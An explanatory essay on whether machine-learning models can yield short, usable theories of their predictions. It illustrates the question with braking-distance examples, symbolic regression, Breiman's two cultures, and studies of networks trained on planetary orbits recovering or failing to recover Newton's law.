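# Whether a machine-learning model can state a simplified theory of its own predictions

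## What it means for a model to state a theory of its predictions

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples to predict something, such as the next position of a planet or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Some models are short enough to print on a card as an equation or a list of rules. Others contain millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model predicts one outcome and not another. Philosophers call such models opaque. Whether an opaque model can yield a short, usable account of its own predictions depends partly on engineering and partly on what people want from science.

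A *theory* of a model's predictions is a statement that is much shorter than the model and lets a person work out what the model will predict for new inputs. A complete printout of the model's numbers would let a reader compute every prediction, but it isn't a theory because it is no shorter than the model. The statement "The model finds patterns in past cases" is short enough, but it isn't a theory either, because nobody can compute a prediction from it.

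People already rely on predictions that come without a theory. Beisbart's (2026) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, opens with AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It has produced structures for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction. This does not settle whether the program helps them understand protein folding any better.

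### How a model learns to predict

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who wants to predict students' mathematics grades from real records of Portuguese schools. The records list 32 attributes of each student, including age, parents' education and grade in Portuguese. The attributes given to the model are its inputs, and the predicted mathematics grade is its output. The model computes the output from the inputs using a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters.

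Training sets the model's weights. A program compares the model's predictions with the known grades, computes the average squared error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats. Researchers keep some records out of training to use as test data, because a low error on the training data is little evidence that the model will predict new records well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks with millions of weights memorized completely random labels.

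The imagined researcher first fits a straight line with one input. The predicted mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20, is 10.46 plus 0.77 for every point by which the student's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. The 10.46 is the prediction for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two subjects. Because each number can be interpreted, the model itself serves as a theory of its predictions.

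She then trains a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units, on all the available attributes. The average squared error on the test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical prediction misses by roughly three grade points instead of four. The comparison somewhat favors the network, since the line used only one attribute. But the network's individual weights no longer mean anything on their own. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the others. A network of this sort is a *purely statistical model*, meaning that engineers fit it only to predict well and don't require that anyone be able to state how it works.

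Freeborn describes geometrically what such a network learns. In the most common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with zero. Stacking these units produces a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. A network that has learned a smooth curve has therefore stored it as a series of straight segments, even if the curve has a one-line formula.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

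A theory can be good in three ways, which people often confuse when they discuss explanations of AI systems. *Accuracy* is how well predictions match the world. *Fidelity* is how well a theory's predictions match those of the model it describes. *Faithfulness* is whether the theory names the factors or steps the model actually uses, not just whether it matches the model's outputs.

An invented example shows the difference between a theory's accuracy and its fidelity. Engineers train a network to predict a car's braking distance at speeds up to 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The car slows by 7 metres per second every second, so elementary physics gives a stopping distance of v²/14 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. The engineers never gave the network this formula, but its outputs match it: 7, 29 and 64 metres at 10, 20 and 30 metres per second. Up to 30 metres per second,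 the theory is accurate because it gives the car's true braking distances, and it has high fidelity because it matches the network's outputs.

Now suppose someone enters a speed of 40. This input is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike those the model was trained on, so no training example constrained the network's predictions there. The network outputs 95 metres. The formula gives 114, which matches the distance measured with a real car on a test track. At this speed, the theory has lost fidelity to the network but is more accurate than the network.

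An inspector who must forecast what an installed braking system will do needs the 95, while a road engineer needs the 114. An explanation that serves the inspector well can still teach its reader something false about cars. Freiesleben and colleagues call the inspector's purpose model audit and the engineer's scientific inference, and complain that methods for explaining models often conflate the two.

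The formula describes the network's outputs but isn't faithful to how the network computes them, because the network adds up straight segments and has no step that squares the speed. A worse failure would be a formula based on the wrong factor. Suppose the training data had also recorded engine noise, which rises with speed, and the network had come to rely on the noise. The formula v²/14 would still match its outputs on ordinary drives. To find out whether the network relies on noise, the engineers would have to intervene by holding the speed fixed, changing the noise reading and checking whether the output changes.

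### Four ways to obtain a theory

A program can search for a short set of rules or an equation that approximates the model's outputs. To get rules, it fits a small flowchart of yes-or-no questions to those outputs. To get an equation, it uses *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers. Unlike ordinary regression, which only adjusts the constants in a formula of fixed form, symbolic regression also searches for the form. A typical program starts with random formulas built from the inputs, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. It alters and recombines them, tunes the constants, and keeps the formulas with the smallest error for their length.

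Reducing the error usually requires a longer formula, and a long enough formula can fit anything. The table shows the method applied to the braking network's three outputs (7, 29 and 64 metres), with length counted as one symbol for each number, variable and operation.

| Formula | Length | Average error at 10, 20 and 30 m/s | Distance at 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 19 m | 29 m |
| 2v | 3 | 9.3 m | 80 m |
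| v²/14 | 4 | 0.3 m | 114 m |
| 2.85v − 21.5 | 5 | 2.2 m | 92.5 m |
| 0.065v² + 0.25v − 2 | 10 | 0 m | 112 m |

The straight line can be ruled out because it is both longer and less accurate than the square law. Each of the other four is the most accurate for its length, so the user has to choose among them, usually by adding a penalty for length to the error. With a penalty of a tenth of a metre per symbol, the total is 0.7 for v²/14 and 1.0 for the ten-symbol formula, so the square law wins. With a penalty of a hundredth of a metre per symbol, the longer formula wins, but only because it perfectly fits the rounding of the three numbers.

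The choice of inputs matters as much as the penalty on complexity. If the search also had to match the network's output of 95 metres at 40 metres per second, the average error of v²/14 would rise to about 5 metres and the straight line would score better. Because the search fits the model's outputs, it finds the physical law only on inputs where those outputs follow the law.

Another approach is to read the mechanism from the model's internals. Researchers record the activity of units while the network runs, or train a *probe*, a simple model that estimates a given quantity from that activity. They then alter the activity to see whether the output changes as their account predicts. If this approach succeeded, it would give a faithful theory. But a unit may not correspond to anything a person has a word for. Freiesleben and colleagues reproduce three pictures that each strongly activate the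 same unit of an image network: a cat's head, the body of a car and a bee. In 2022 they judged it hopeless to analyze single elements of networks that were not designed to have readable parts. That judgment does not settle what researchers can learn from combinations of units.

With a language model, a much easier option is to ask the model for its reasons. It can describe them after giving an answer or produce *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, before giving one. Either way, the result is text that people can read. But a language model can write a plausible account of a decision whether or not the account describes the computation behind that decision, so the account's fidelity and faithfulness both need testing.

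These three approaches give an *extracted theory*, one that somebody obtains from a model after training. The alternative is a *built-in theory*, which the model's design forces it to use. The standard equations for an epidemic show how far this can go. Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, use them as their contrast to machine learning. The equations divide a population into susceptible people (S), infected people (I) and people who have recovered or died (R). In their usual form, with the three as fractions of the population, they are

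dS/dt = −βSI,  dI/dt = βSI − γI,  dR/dt = γI.

Susceptible people become infected through contact with infected people at a rate set by β, and infected people leave the infected group at a rate set by γ. The equations come from knowledge of how diseases spread, and data are used only to estimate the two constants. The model makes its predictions with the same equations that state its theory, which guarantees fidelity and faithfulness. The predictions may still be inaccurate, because an epidemic may not behave as the equations assume. *Breiman's two cultures* (2021) treats models derived from scientific theory as a third kind, beside simple statistical models and flexible learned ones, and recommends hybrids that build theory into a learned model.

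### The case for prediction alone

The two cultures in that title come from Breiman's (2001) polemic *Statistical Modeling*, which describes nature as a box that turns inputs into outputs. One culture assumes a simple mechanism inside the box, fits its constants and draws conclusions from them. The other treats the inside as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts the outputs well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and thought it had led the field astray, because conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model and may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

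One of Breiman's two main arguments was what he called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations will typically predict almost equally well but differ in which variables they make important. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. A readable equation may therefore be one of many equally good accounts of the same data.

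The other argument was that simpler models are less accurate. Breiman compared single decision trees, which are easy-to-follow flowcharts of questions, with random forests, which combine the votes of many randomly varied trees. The forest's error was 6.2% on images of handwritten ZIP Code digits, compared with 17.1% for the single tree, and 2.9% on breast cancer data, compared with 5.9%. On diabetes data the errors were close, at 24.2% and 25.3%. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

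This advice leaves more room for theories than it seems to, as Breiman's own best example shows. In a data set of 155 hepatitis patients, a forecast that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, the standard readable method in medicine, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time to see how much the forest's error grew. Two closely related variables stood out, neither of which the logistic regression had ranked among its most important. When he reran logistic regression with just one of them, its error was 15.7%, compared with 17.4% using all nineteen variables. The data set is small, and he chose the variable after seeing the data, but the forest had helped him find a shorter and more accurate readable model.

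Later defenders of prediction go further and doubt that some subjects have a short theory at all. Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms because the fine detail has little effect at that scale. But in a folding protein, the hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and surrounding water all act together at roughly the same scale, so no detail can be discarded. The computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote in 2019 that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, thinks biologists are now learning what AI researchers learned earlier, that their own knowledge can get in the way.

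*The new era of predictive biology* (Kimmel, 2026) argues that to predict the future state of a system "*is* understanding", so nothing is missing from a model that only predicts. Few differential equations predict a cell's development or its response to a drug precisely enough to be useful, whereas a model trained on broad data can search possibilities that no laboratory could test. For example, testing every DNA sequence 100 letters long would take about 10⁶⁰ experiments.

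None of this proves that a short theory of protein folding or of the cell is impossible. Failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. So is a black box's success, since the braking network also succeeded even though the short formula v²/14 existed. Winsberg's point about scale is stronger because it gives a reason to expect that a given subject will be hard to compress. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defends readable models against Breiman with a mathematical argument that when many different models predict equally well, as they tend to when outcomes are noisy, some of them are likely to be simple.

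### The case for theories

The statistician D. R. Cox replied to Breiman in the same issue. He accepted that a black box may be best when the cases to predict resemble the data, as in short-term economic forecasting, but much prediction concerns cases that do not. His examples were how the epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease would progress in the United Kingdom, and how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by a tenth. Past cases do not answer such questions directly, and predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and wrote "I agree," though he disputed much else in Cox's comment.

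A theory has parts that can be reused, so it can carry over to new situations where a black box does not. In the braking formula, 14 is twice the rate at which the car slows. On ice the rate might fall from 7 to 2, and anyone who knows where the 14 came from can write v²/4 without measuring braking on ice. The network has no such number to change. The physics blog 4gravitons' *Generalizing a Black Box Theory* makes the same point about the Standard Model of particle physics, whose fields and particles also help explain atoms and stars, which are far removed from the collider data that fixed its constants. The post then softens the contrast by noting that researchers who simulate the climate often treat the simulation as a black box, running it under many conditions and looking for a pattern they can explain. Researchers can experiment on a learned model in the same way.

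Theories also help people find mistakes. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which power engineers could read. The engineers' comments exposed faults in the data and led the team to refine the problem, which made the whole project more accurate. This is only one case, reported by an advocate of interpretable models, but it is easy to see why readability would help, since an expert can object to a stated factor but not to a million weights.

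People may also want a theory because they value understanding for its own sake. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* presents a theory as a summary of a much larger body of observations, short enough for a person to hold in mind and reason through. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical spike of a nerve cell with equations in four variables. The equations predicted the spike's shape and explained it by sodium flowing in quickly and potassium flowing out slowly. AlphaFold gives people nothing comparable to reason from. The essay concedes that the public pays for science because of its benefits and would probably not mind getting them without the understanding. It therefore defends theories on the grounds that they transfer to new situations, as Newton's single law applies to both orbits and falling apples.

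Kimmel and The Transmitter mean different things by understanding, and Freeborn offers a definition that both could use. By this definition, a system understands a property of its subject to the degree that it contains a model that compresses real regularities and supports reliable predictions from them. Memorised examples don't count. Freeborn hypothesises that current networks often have such understanding, but in a fractured form, made up of many fragments that work locally but correspond poorly to the subject's natural variables and are only weakly unified by general principles. On this view, a network can understand something that no person does. Requiring a theory that a person can use is then a further demand, and meeting it may reduce accuracy.

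### Whether any learning is free of theory

Some philosophers object to how the two sides have set up the argument. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, denies that machine learning ever works without theory. All learning from examples extends a finite set of observations to new cases, and philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have accepted that observations alone cannot justify that step. The "no free lunch" theorems are a mathematical version of this point. If every way the world might continue is equally likely, no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases. The braking data up to 30 metres per second are consistent with a distance of 95 metres at 40 metres per second, and also with one of 500 metres. A network arrives at one answer because of its *inductive bias*, the kind of pattern it tends to learn when the data leave several possibilities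 open.

Andrews supports the argument with two cases. The designers of AlphaFold 2 supplied related protein sequences that carry evolutionary information, built the network around pairs of amino acids, and penalised predictions that violated the known geometry of chemical bonds, so the system did not rely on raw data alone, though it can appear to. The other case is a popular procedure in the study of gene activity that compresses measurements of thousands of genes per cell into a two-dimensional coloured picture. Its users praise it for being free of human preconceptions. When two computational biologists, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter, applied it to a shape they already knew, the picture lost the original structure and introduced groupings that had never existed. These two cases cannot show that theory explains why one succeeded and the other failed, but they do show that assumptions enter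 an analysis whether or not anyone acknowledges them.

Termine and colleagues reply that this conflates using a model with building one. They agree that scientists need knowledge of the subject to use a model's output, but argue that engineers can choose a design and adjust its weights on technical grounds, without consulting biology or economics. By "theory" they mean knowledge of the particular subject, so a network's general inductive bias is not a counterexample to their claim. Strictly, AlphaFold is not one either, because they claim only that such knowledge is not needed to build an accurate model, and they allow that builders often use it. Neither paper settles the empirical question of whether AlphaFold would have worked without the chemistry.

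Both papers are about the theory that goes into a model. Even if Andrews is right on every point, building theory into a model does not provide a theory of its predictions. AlphaFold's designers built a good deal of biochemistry into it, but nobody can work out the next structure it will predict from a short set of rules.

### Three questions to ask of a model

The dispute has no general answer, because some subjects can be simplified further than others. For a particular model, researchers can test three narrower questions. To find out whether a compact theory of its predictions exists, they write down a candidate and measure its fidelity to the model on inputs not used to find it. To find out whether the model itself works by that theory, they intervene on its inputs or internals. To find out whether requiring the theory makes predictions or decisions better or worse, they compare people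 or systems that use the theory with others that don't, on the same cases.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. A compact theory matches the braking network's predictions up to 30 metres per second, but the network does not use that theory to compute them. At 40 metres per second, the theory predicts a stopping distance 19 metres longer than the network does, and the car needs all of that extra distance to stop.

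## Planetary orbits: when a network yields Newton's law and when it does not

Planetary motion is a convenient test case because physicists already know the right theory and can check a network against it. In fact they have two theories, of different kinds. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a particular point on the ellipse's long axis. Someone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict its future ones very accurately. But the ellipse gives no reason why planets move that way, and it is little use for problems other than tracing orbits. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

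F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant of nature. Dividing the force on a body by its mass gives its acceleration, and adding up the accelerations moment by moment gives its path.

A network trained only on positions could predict in Kepler's way, in Newton's way or in a way that has no name. Researchers have reported all three, and the differences come mostly from how they designed and tested the network.

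### Newton's law from thirty years of data

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies from NASA's Horizons service: the sun, the planets and the moons heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms. The data ran from January 1980 to January 2013 at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated it on the last three. They did not give it the masses.

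The model was a graph network, which treats a system as points joined by lines. Here the points were the bodies and the lines were the 465 pairs of bodies. Each body also had one adjustable number that did not change over time. For each pair, a small neural network called the edge function took in the displacement between the two bodies and their two numbers, and output a three-dimensional vector. The program assigned this vector to one body and its opposite to the other. To predict a body's acceleration, it added up the body's vectors and divided the total by the body's number. Training adjusted the edge function's weights and the bodies' numbers until the predicted accelerations came close to the real ones.

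The design already includes two of Newton's laws of motion. Making the arrows equal and opposite applies his third law, and dividing by a number that belongs to the body applies his second, F = ma. The arrow can therefore only represent a force, and the number only a mass. The network received only relative positions, so it could not treat any location as special, and the researchers randomly rotated the whole system during training to keep it from favoring any direction. They left open how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

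The trained network's predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2% on the validation years. Its orbits still drifted away from the real ones after several months, because it predicted one half-hour step at a time and small errors grew.

PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression, then searched for a formula that reproduced the edge function's outputs on 500 examples. It could add, subtract, multiply and divide. The researchers also supplied the precomputed distance r, which shortened the formula it had to find. PySR tested more than a hundred million candidates.

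It does not choose among them with a fixed penalty per symbol, as in the braking example. It keeps the most accurate formula of each length and scores each one by its improvement on the next shorter one:

score = ln(error of the shorter formula ÷ error of the longer formula) ÷ symbols added.

Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, which introduces a software package for extracting formulas from parts of networks, list the candidates for a simulated system with an inverse-square force. These are the five longest, without their constant factors and added constants:

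| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δx/r³ | 12 | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| m₂Δx/r³ | 14 | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| m₂(Δx + Δy)/r³ | 16 | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 18 | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy)/r³ | 20 | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two bodies, and Δx/r³ is the horizontal part of an inverse-square force. Including the vertical part halves the error, and so does correcting the proportion between the two parts. Adding 0.06 to the mass lowers the error by only 2%, so the resulting formula scores much lower and the formula of length 18 is chosen.

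For the solar system, Newton's law of gravitation scored highest, with a value for the gravitational constant very close to the true one. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with this formula, the predicted orbits became more accurate than the network's own. Re-estimating the masses with the formula in place reduced their average error from the network's 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were then as good as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

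The mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely pull on anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. Under Newton's law, a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also proportionally harder to move, so its mass doesn't affect its own acceleration and can be inferred only from the motion of its neighbors.

A compact theory of this network's predictions exists, and using it improved the predictions. The network itself works only partly by that theory. It adds up forces between pairs and divides by masses because its designers built it to. Inside the edge function, however, layers of simple units only approximate the inverse-square law, which is why replacing them with the formula helped. Lemos and colleagues say that the recovery depended on the built-in laws, and they present it as a check of the method on a well-known law.

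### Why the design of the network mattered

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a forerunner of this work, explains what the built-in structure does. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues trained graph networks on simulated systems without requiring the edge function's output, which they called a message, to be a force. A second network turned the sum of a body's messages into a change in its motion.

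Their argument concerns how many numbers a message contains. Call the messages e₁, e₂ and so on, the true forces f₁, f₂ and so on, and the second network φ. If the system predicts perfectly with a single neighbor, then φ(e₁) = f₁. If it also predicts perfectly with several neighbors, then

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

A function with this property can only stretch, rotate or mix its inputs. When a message has exactly as many numbers as space has dimensions, the mixing can be undone, so each message must be a linear transformation of the true force.

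A longer message allows "cheating", the paper's term for a shortcut in which the edge function copies a neighbor's mass and position into the message and leaves the second network to work out the force. This could give accurate predictions for the number of bodies in the training data but fail when another body is added. In experiments consistent with this explanation, networks trained on four or six bodies with messages of two or three numbers were much more accurate with additional bodies than networks with longer messages, whose errors grew sharply.

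Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, measured how closely messages matched the true forces using R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a fit no better than the average. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, R² was 0.004 when messages had 100 numbers and 0.993 when they had two. A third network's messages also had 100 numbers, but training penalized it for using them, and its R² was 0.990. The researchers did not need to know the right number in advance to use the penalty.

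The networks' prediction errors did not reflect any of this. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment, the average error for the inverse-square force was 24.1 with messages of 100 numbers and 25.3 with messages of two. Yet symbolic regression found the right form of the force in both numbers of the short message and in only one of the two numbers tested from the long message.

### A transformer without built-in physics

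Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network with none of this structure, a transformer with 109 million weights. Transformers, the general-purpose design behind language models, read a sequence of items called tokens and predict the next one. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions at intervals of a week or six months, 20 billion tokens in all. To turn positions into tokens, they cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide.

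The transformer predicted very well on solar systems it had not been trained on, with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Newton's law is, in one sense, a compact theory of the transformer's predictions. The simulated planets obey it and the predictions match the planets, so it has very high fidelity to the transformer. Kepler's ellipses would match just as well, so to tell what the transformer relies on, the researchers needed a task on which different theories give different results.

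Their method, the inductive bias probe, is based on how scientists use theories. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics can draw sound conclusions from very few measurements, because the theory determines which situations are alike. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current *state*, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two sequences that end in the same state therefore have the same future, even if their pasts differ. A network that has learned this should treat such sequences alike on a new task.

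The researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. The quantity to predict was a simple function of the state, a different random mixture in each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset and recorded its predictions for new sequences. Because 100 examples are consistent with many functions, these predictions had no single right answer, so the researchers trained an *oracle* on the same examples for comparison. The oracle was a simple model that received the true state directly instead of having to infer it from a sequence. If the transformer extrapolated from the state, pairs of sequences that got similar predictions from the oracle would also get similar predictions from the transformer.

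The transformer's predictions mostly didn't reflect how similar the orbits' states were. It gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. The result was much the same in an easier version with only two bodies of comparable mass.

A second test dealt with force directly. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using about 9,000 two-body systems. Then they ran symbolic regression on its predictions for five random samples of new systems. Newton's law did not appear in any of the five, and each sample gave a different formula. One was

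F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The oracle for this test predicted the force by averaging the two most similar known states. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave the correct law all five times. The data and the search were therefore good enough to find the law, and the fault lay with the transformer's predictions.

The search could use sines, cosines and exponentials, and it has to return a formula even when no short one fits, so the five formulas are not good evidence of five laws stored in the network. The output looks quite different when a network gets a task nearly right. Tan and colleagues ran symbolic regression on a small language model's answers to three-digit multiplications and got x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)), which is the correct product x₀x₁ plus an odd correction that is usually tiny. None of the five orbital formulas is recognizable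 as an inverse-square law plus errors. The best reading is that no compact theory of the transformer's force predictions exists, or at least none that PySR could find.

Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello hint at what a network may learn instead. Their transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they fine-tuned a network trained on Othello to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal. The network had kept enough information about the position to predict moves but had lost some of the rest. Likewise, a network can predict orbits without computing forces if something else predicts the next position equally well.

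The researchers also gave a small force-prediction test to three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with force values for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The researchers did not tell the models that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three companies' training data surely included Newton's law in words. The ability to state a law is evidently separate from the ability to apply it to unlabeled numbers, at least in those models.

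### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning may damage what the test is supposed to measure, because it changes the network's weights. The paper proposes leaving the network unchanged and using a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. Such a probe is too simple to work out a complicated law by itself, so its success suggests that the network has already done most of the computation. Symbolic regression is then run on the probe's output.

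Repeating the orbit experiment this way recovered the inverse-square dependence on distance. In tests on new conditions, the probe's estimates could correlate with the true quantities at above 0.90, while fine-tuning could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. In the orbit network, fine-tuning reduced the error by discarding quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on ones that stay constant, such as mass.

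The formulas from the earlier experiment fit this diagnosis fairly well. Three of the five contain a mass but no distance. A network that had lost information about distance during fine-tuning would produce this kind of result.

Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a network appear to have already learned physics that it had not. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova explosion well. The linear probe correctly found little physics in them. A fully fine-tuned network nevertheless predicted the internal energy with an average error of only 18%, because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

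This result seriously weakens the claim that the orbit transformer contains no Newtonian physics, but not the claim that it fails to use Newtonian physics when people adapt it to a new task, which is how people use most large pretrained networks. The two results are compatible because information about force may be present in the network and still not guide what it learns next. The linear probe also shows only that a quantity can be read off the network, not that the network's predictions depend on it.

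### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the transformer's failure to three design choices and changed them one at a time.

The first was cutting space into bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. Neighboring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published transformer and found that it had learned this only partly. The best linear fit for predicting a bin's coordinate from its numbers had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

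More bins make this harder. In a simplified experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The simplest remedy is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

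Vafa and colleagues had tried ordinary numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that a transformer generates an orbit by treating each prediction as input for the next. With ordinary numbers, a small error in one step shifts the next, and before long the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Bins limit these errors because each prediction must be one of a fixed set of positions. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers beat bins at every training set size they tried.

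These two changes improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. That took a third change, to the context length, which is the number of past positions the network can use. To see why it matters, take a planet at position r(t), with steps of length Δt. If no force acted, the planet would repeat its last step and arrive at 2r(t) − r(t − Δt). Gravity bends the path by roughly the acceleration a times Δt², so

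r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt².

Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and its position is recorded at time steps of 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Repeating the last step gives (1.020, 0.199), which is outside the orbit. Adding the acceleration term, −0.04 in the horizontal direction, gives (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimals. A network with only two positions needs something equivalent to the force to make this correction, whereas a network with a hundred positions can fit the whole ellipse and follow it. In the data that Liu and colleagues simulated, even the slowest planet completes its orbit in about 89 steps.

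They trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the quantities each theory uses. For Newton's theory, these were the size and direction of the force. For Kepler's, they were the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector that gives the ellipse's orientation and how stretched it is.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
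|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Even with the long context, the probe recovers the force with an R² of 0.9. Neither theory disappears completely because all the simulated planets orbit the same sun, so a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its ellipse. Any network that predicts well will contain something correlated with both. The difference in precision is still large, since the probe leaves 10% of the variation in force unexplained with the long context and 0.1% with the short one.

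The single sun also limits the result. In the earlier experiment, the suns had between half and five times the mass of ours. A network needs at least three positions to work out a sun's mass, because two give the planet's velocity but not how gravity is changing it. Two are enough only when every orbit shares one sun. Because there is only one sun, the "force" that the probe found depends only on the planet's position and not on any mass, so it is a smaller part of Newton's law than the solar-system study recovered.

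The longer context gave better predictions than the shorter one that produced Newton's law. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, since an ellipse fitted to many points averages out their errors, while a force estimated from two points passes its errors on to every later step. I think the network did worse with the shorter context because it had so little information to apply the law to, not because of the law itself, which generated the data.

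According to the paper, a probe can find force only if somebody already suspects that force is what to look for, and the network does not output an equation. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying a concept that researchers expect and discovering one that they don't. The probes for force and ellipses are clearly verification. If nobody had known about either concept, researchers could not have interpreted the two networks and would have seen only that one was slightly more accurate.

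Changing a system and observing the effect gives firmer evidence of what the system relies on than a probe does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, did this with networks that control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. The networks learn an internal simulation of their surroundings, which should let them plan ahead. Several scored well on their tasks although their internal simulations went wrong within a few steps. In one system, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the parts trained directly on the task's reward and planned with the internal simulation alone. Versions with accurate simulations did as well as before. Versions that had learned the pendulum and cart tasks from images did far worse, so the removed parts must have been making up for a bad simulation. Good performance without the right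 dynamics therefore also occurs in tasks other than predicting orbits and in networks other than the 2025 transformer.

### When a formula beats its network

In the solar-system study, the extracted formula made more accurate predictions than the network. The same has happened in two other cases, where the formula was not a textbook law.

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues studied dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. They used a simulated universe with 215,854 halos and trained a graph network on each halo and its neighbors. From the network they extracted a new formula, which adds up the masses of the neighbors, gives nearer ones more weight, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand, based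 on the total mass within a fixed distance.

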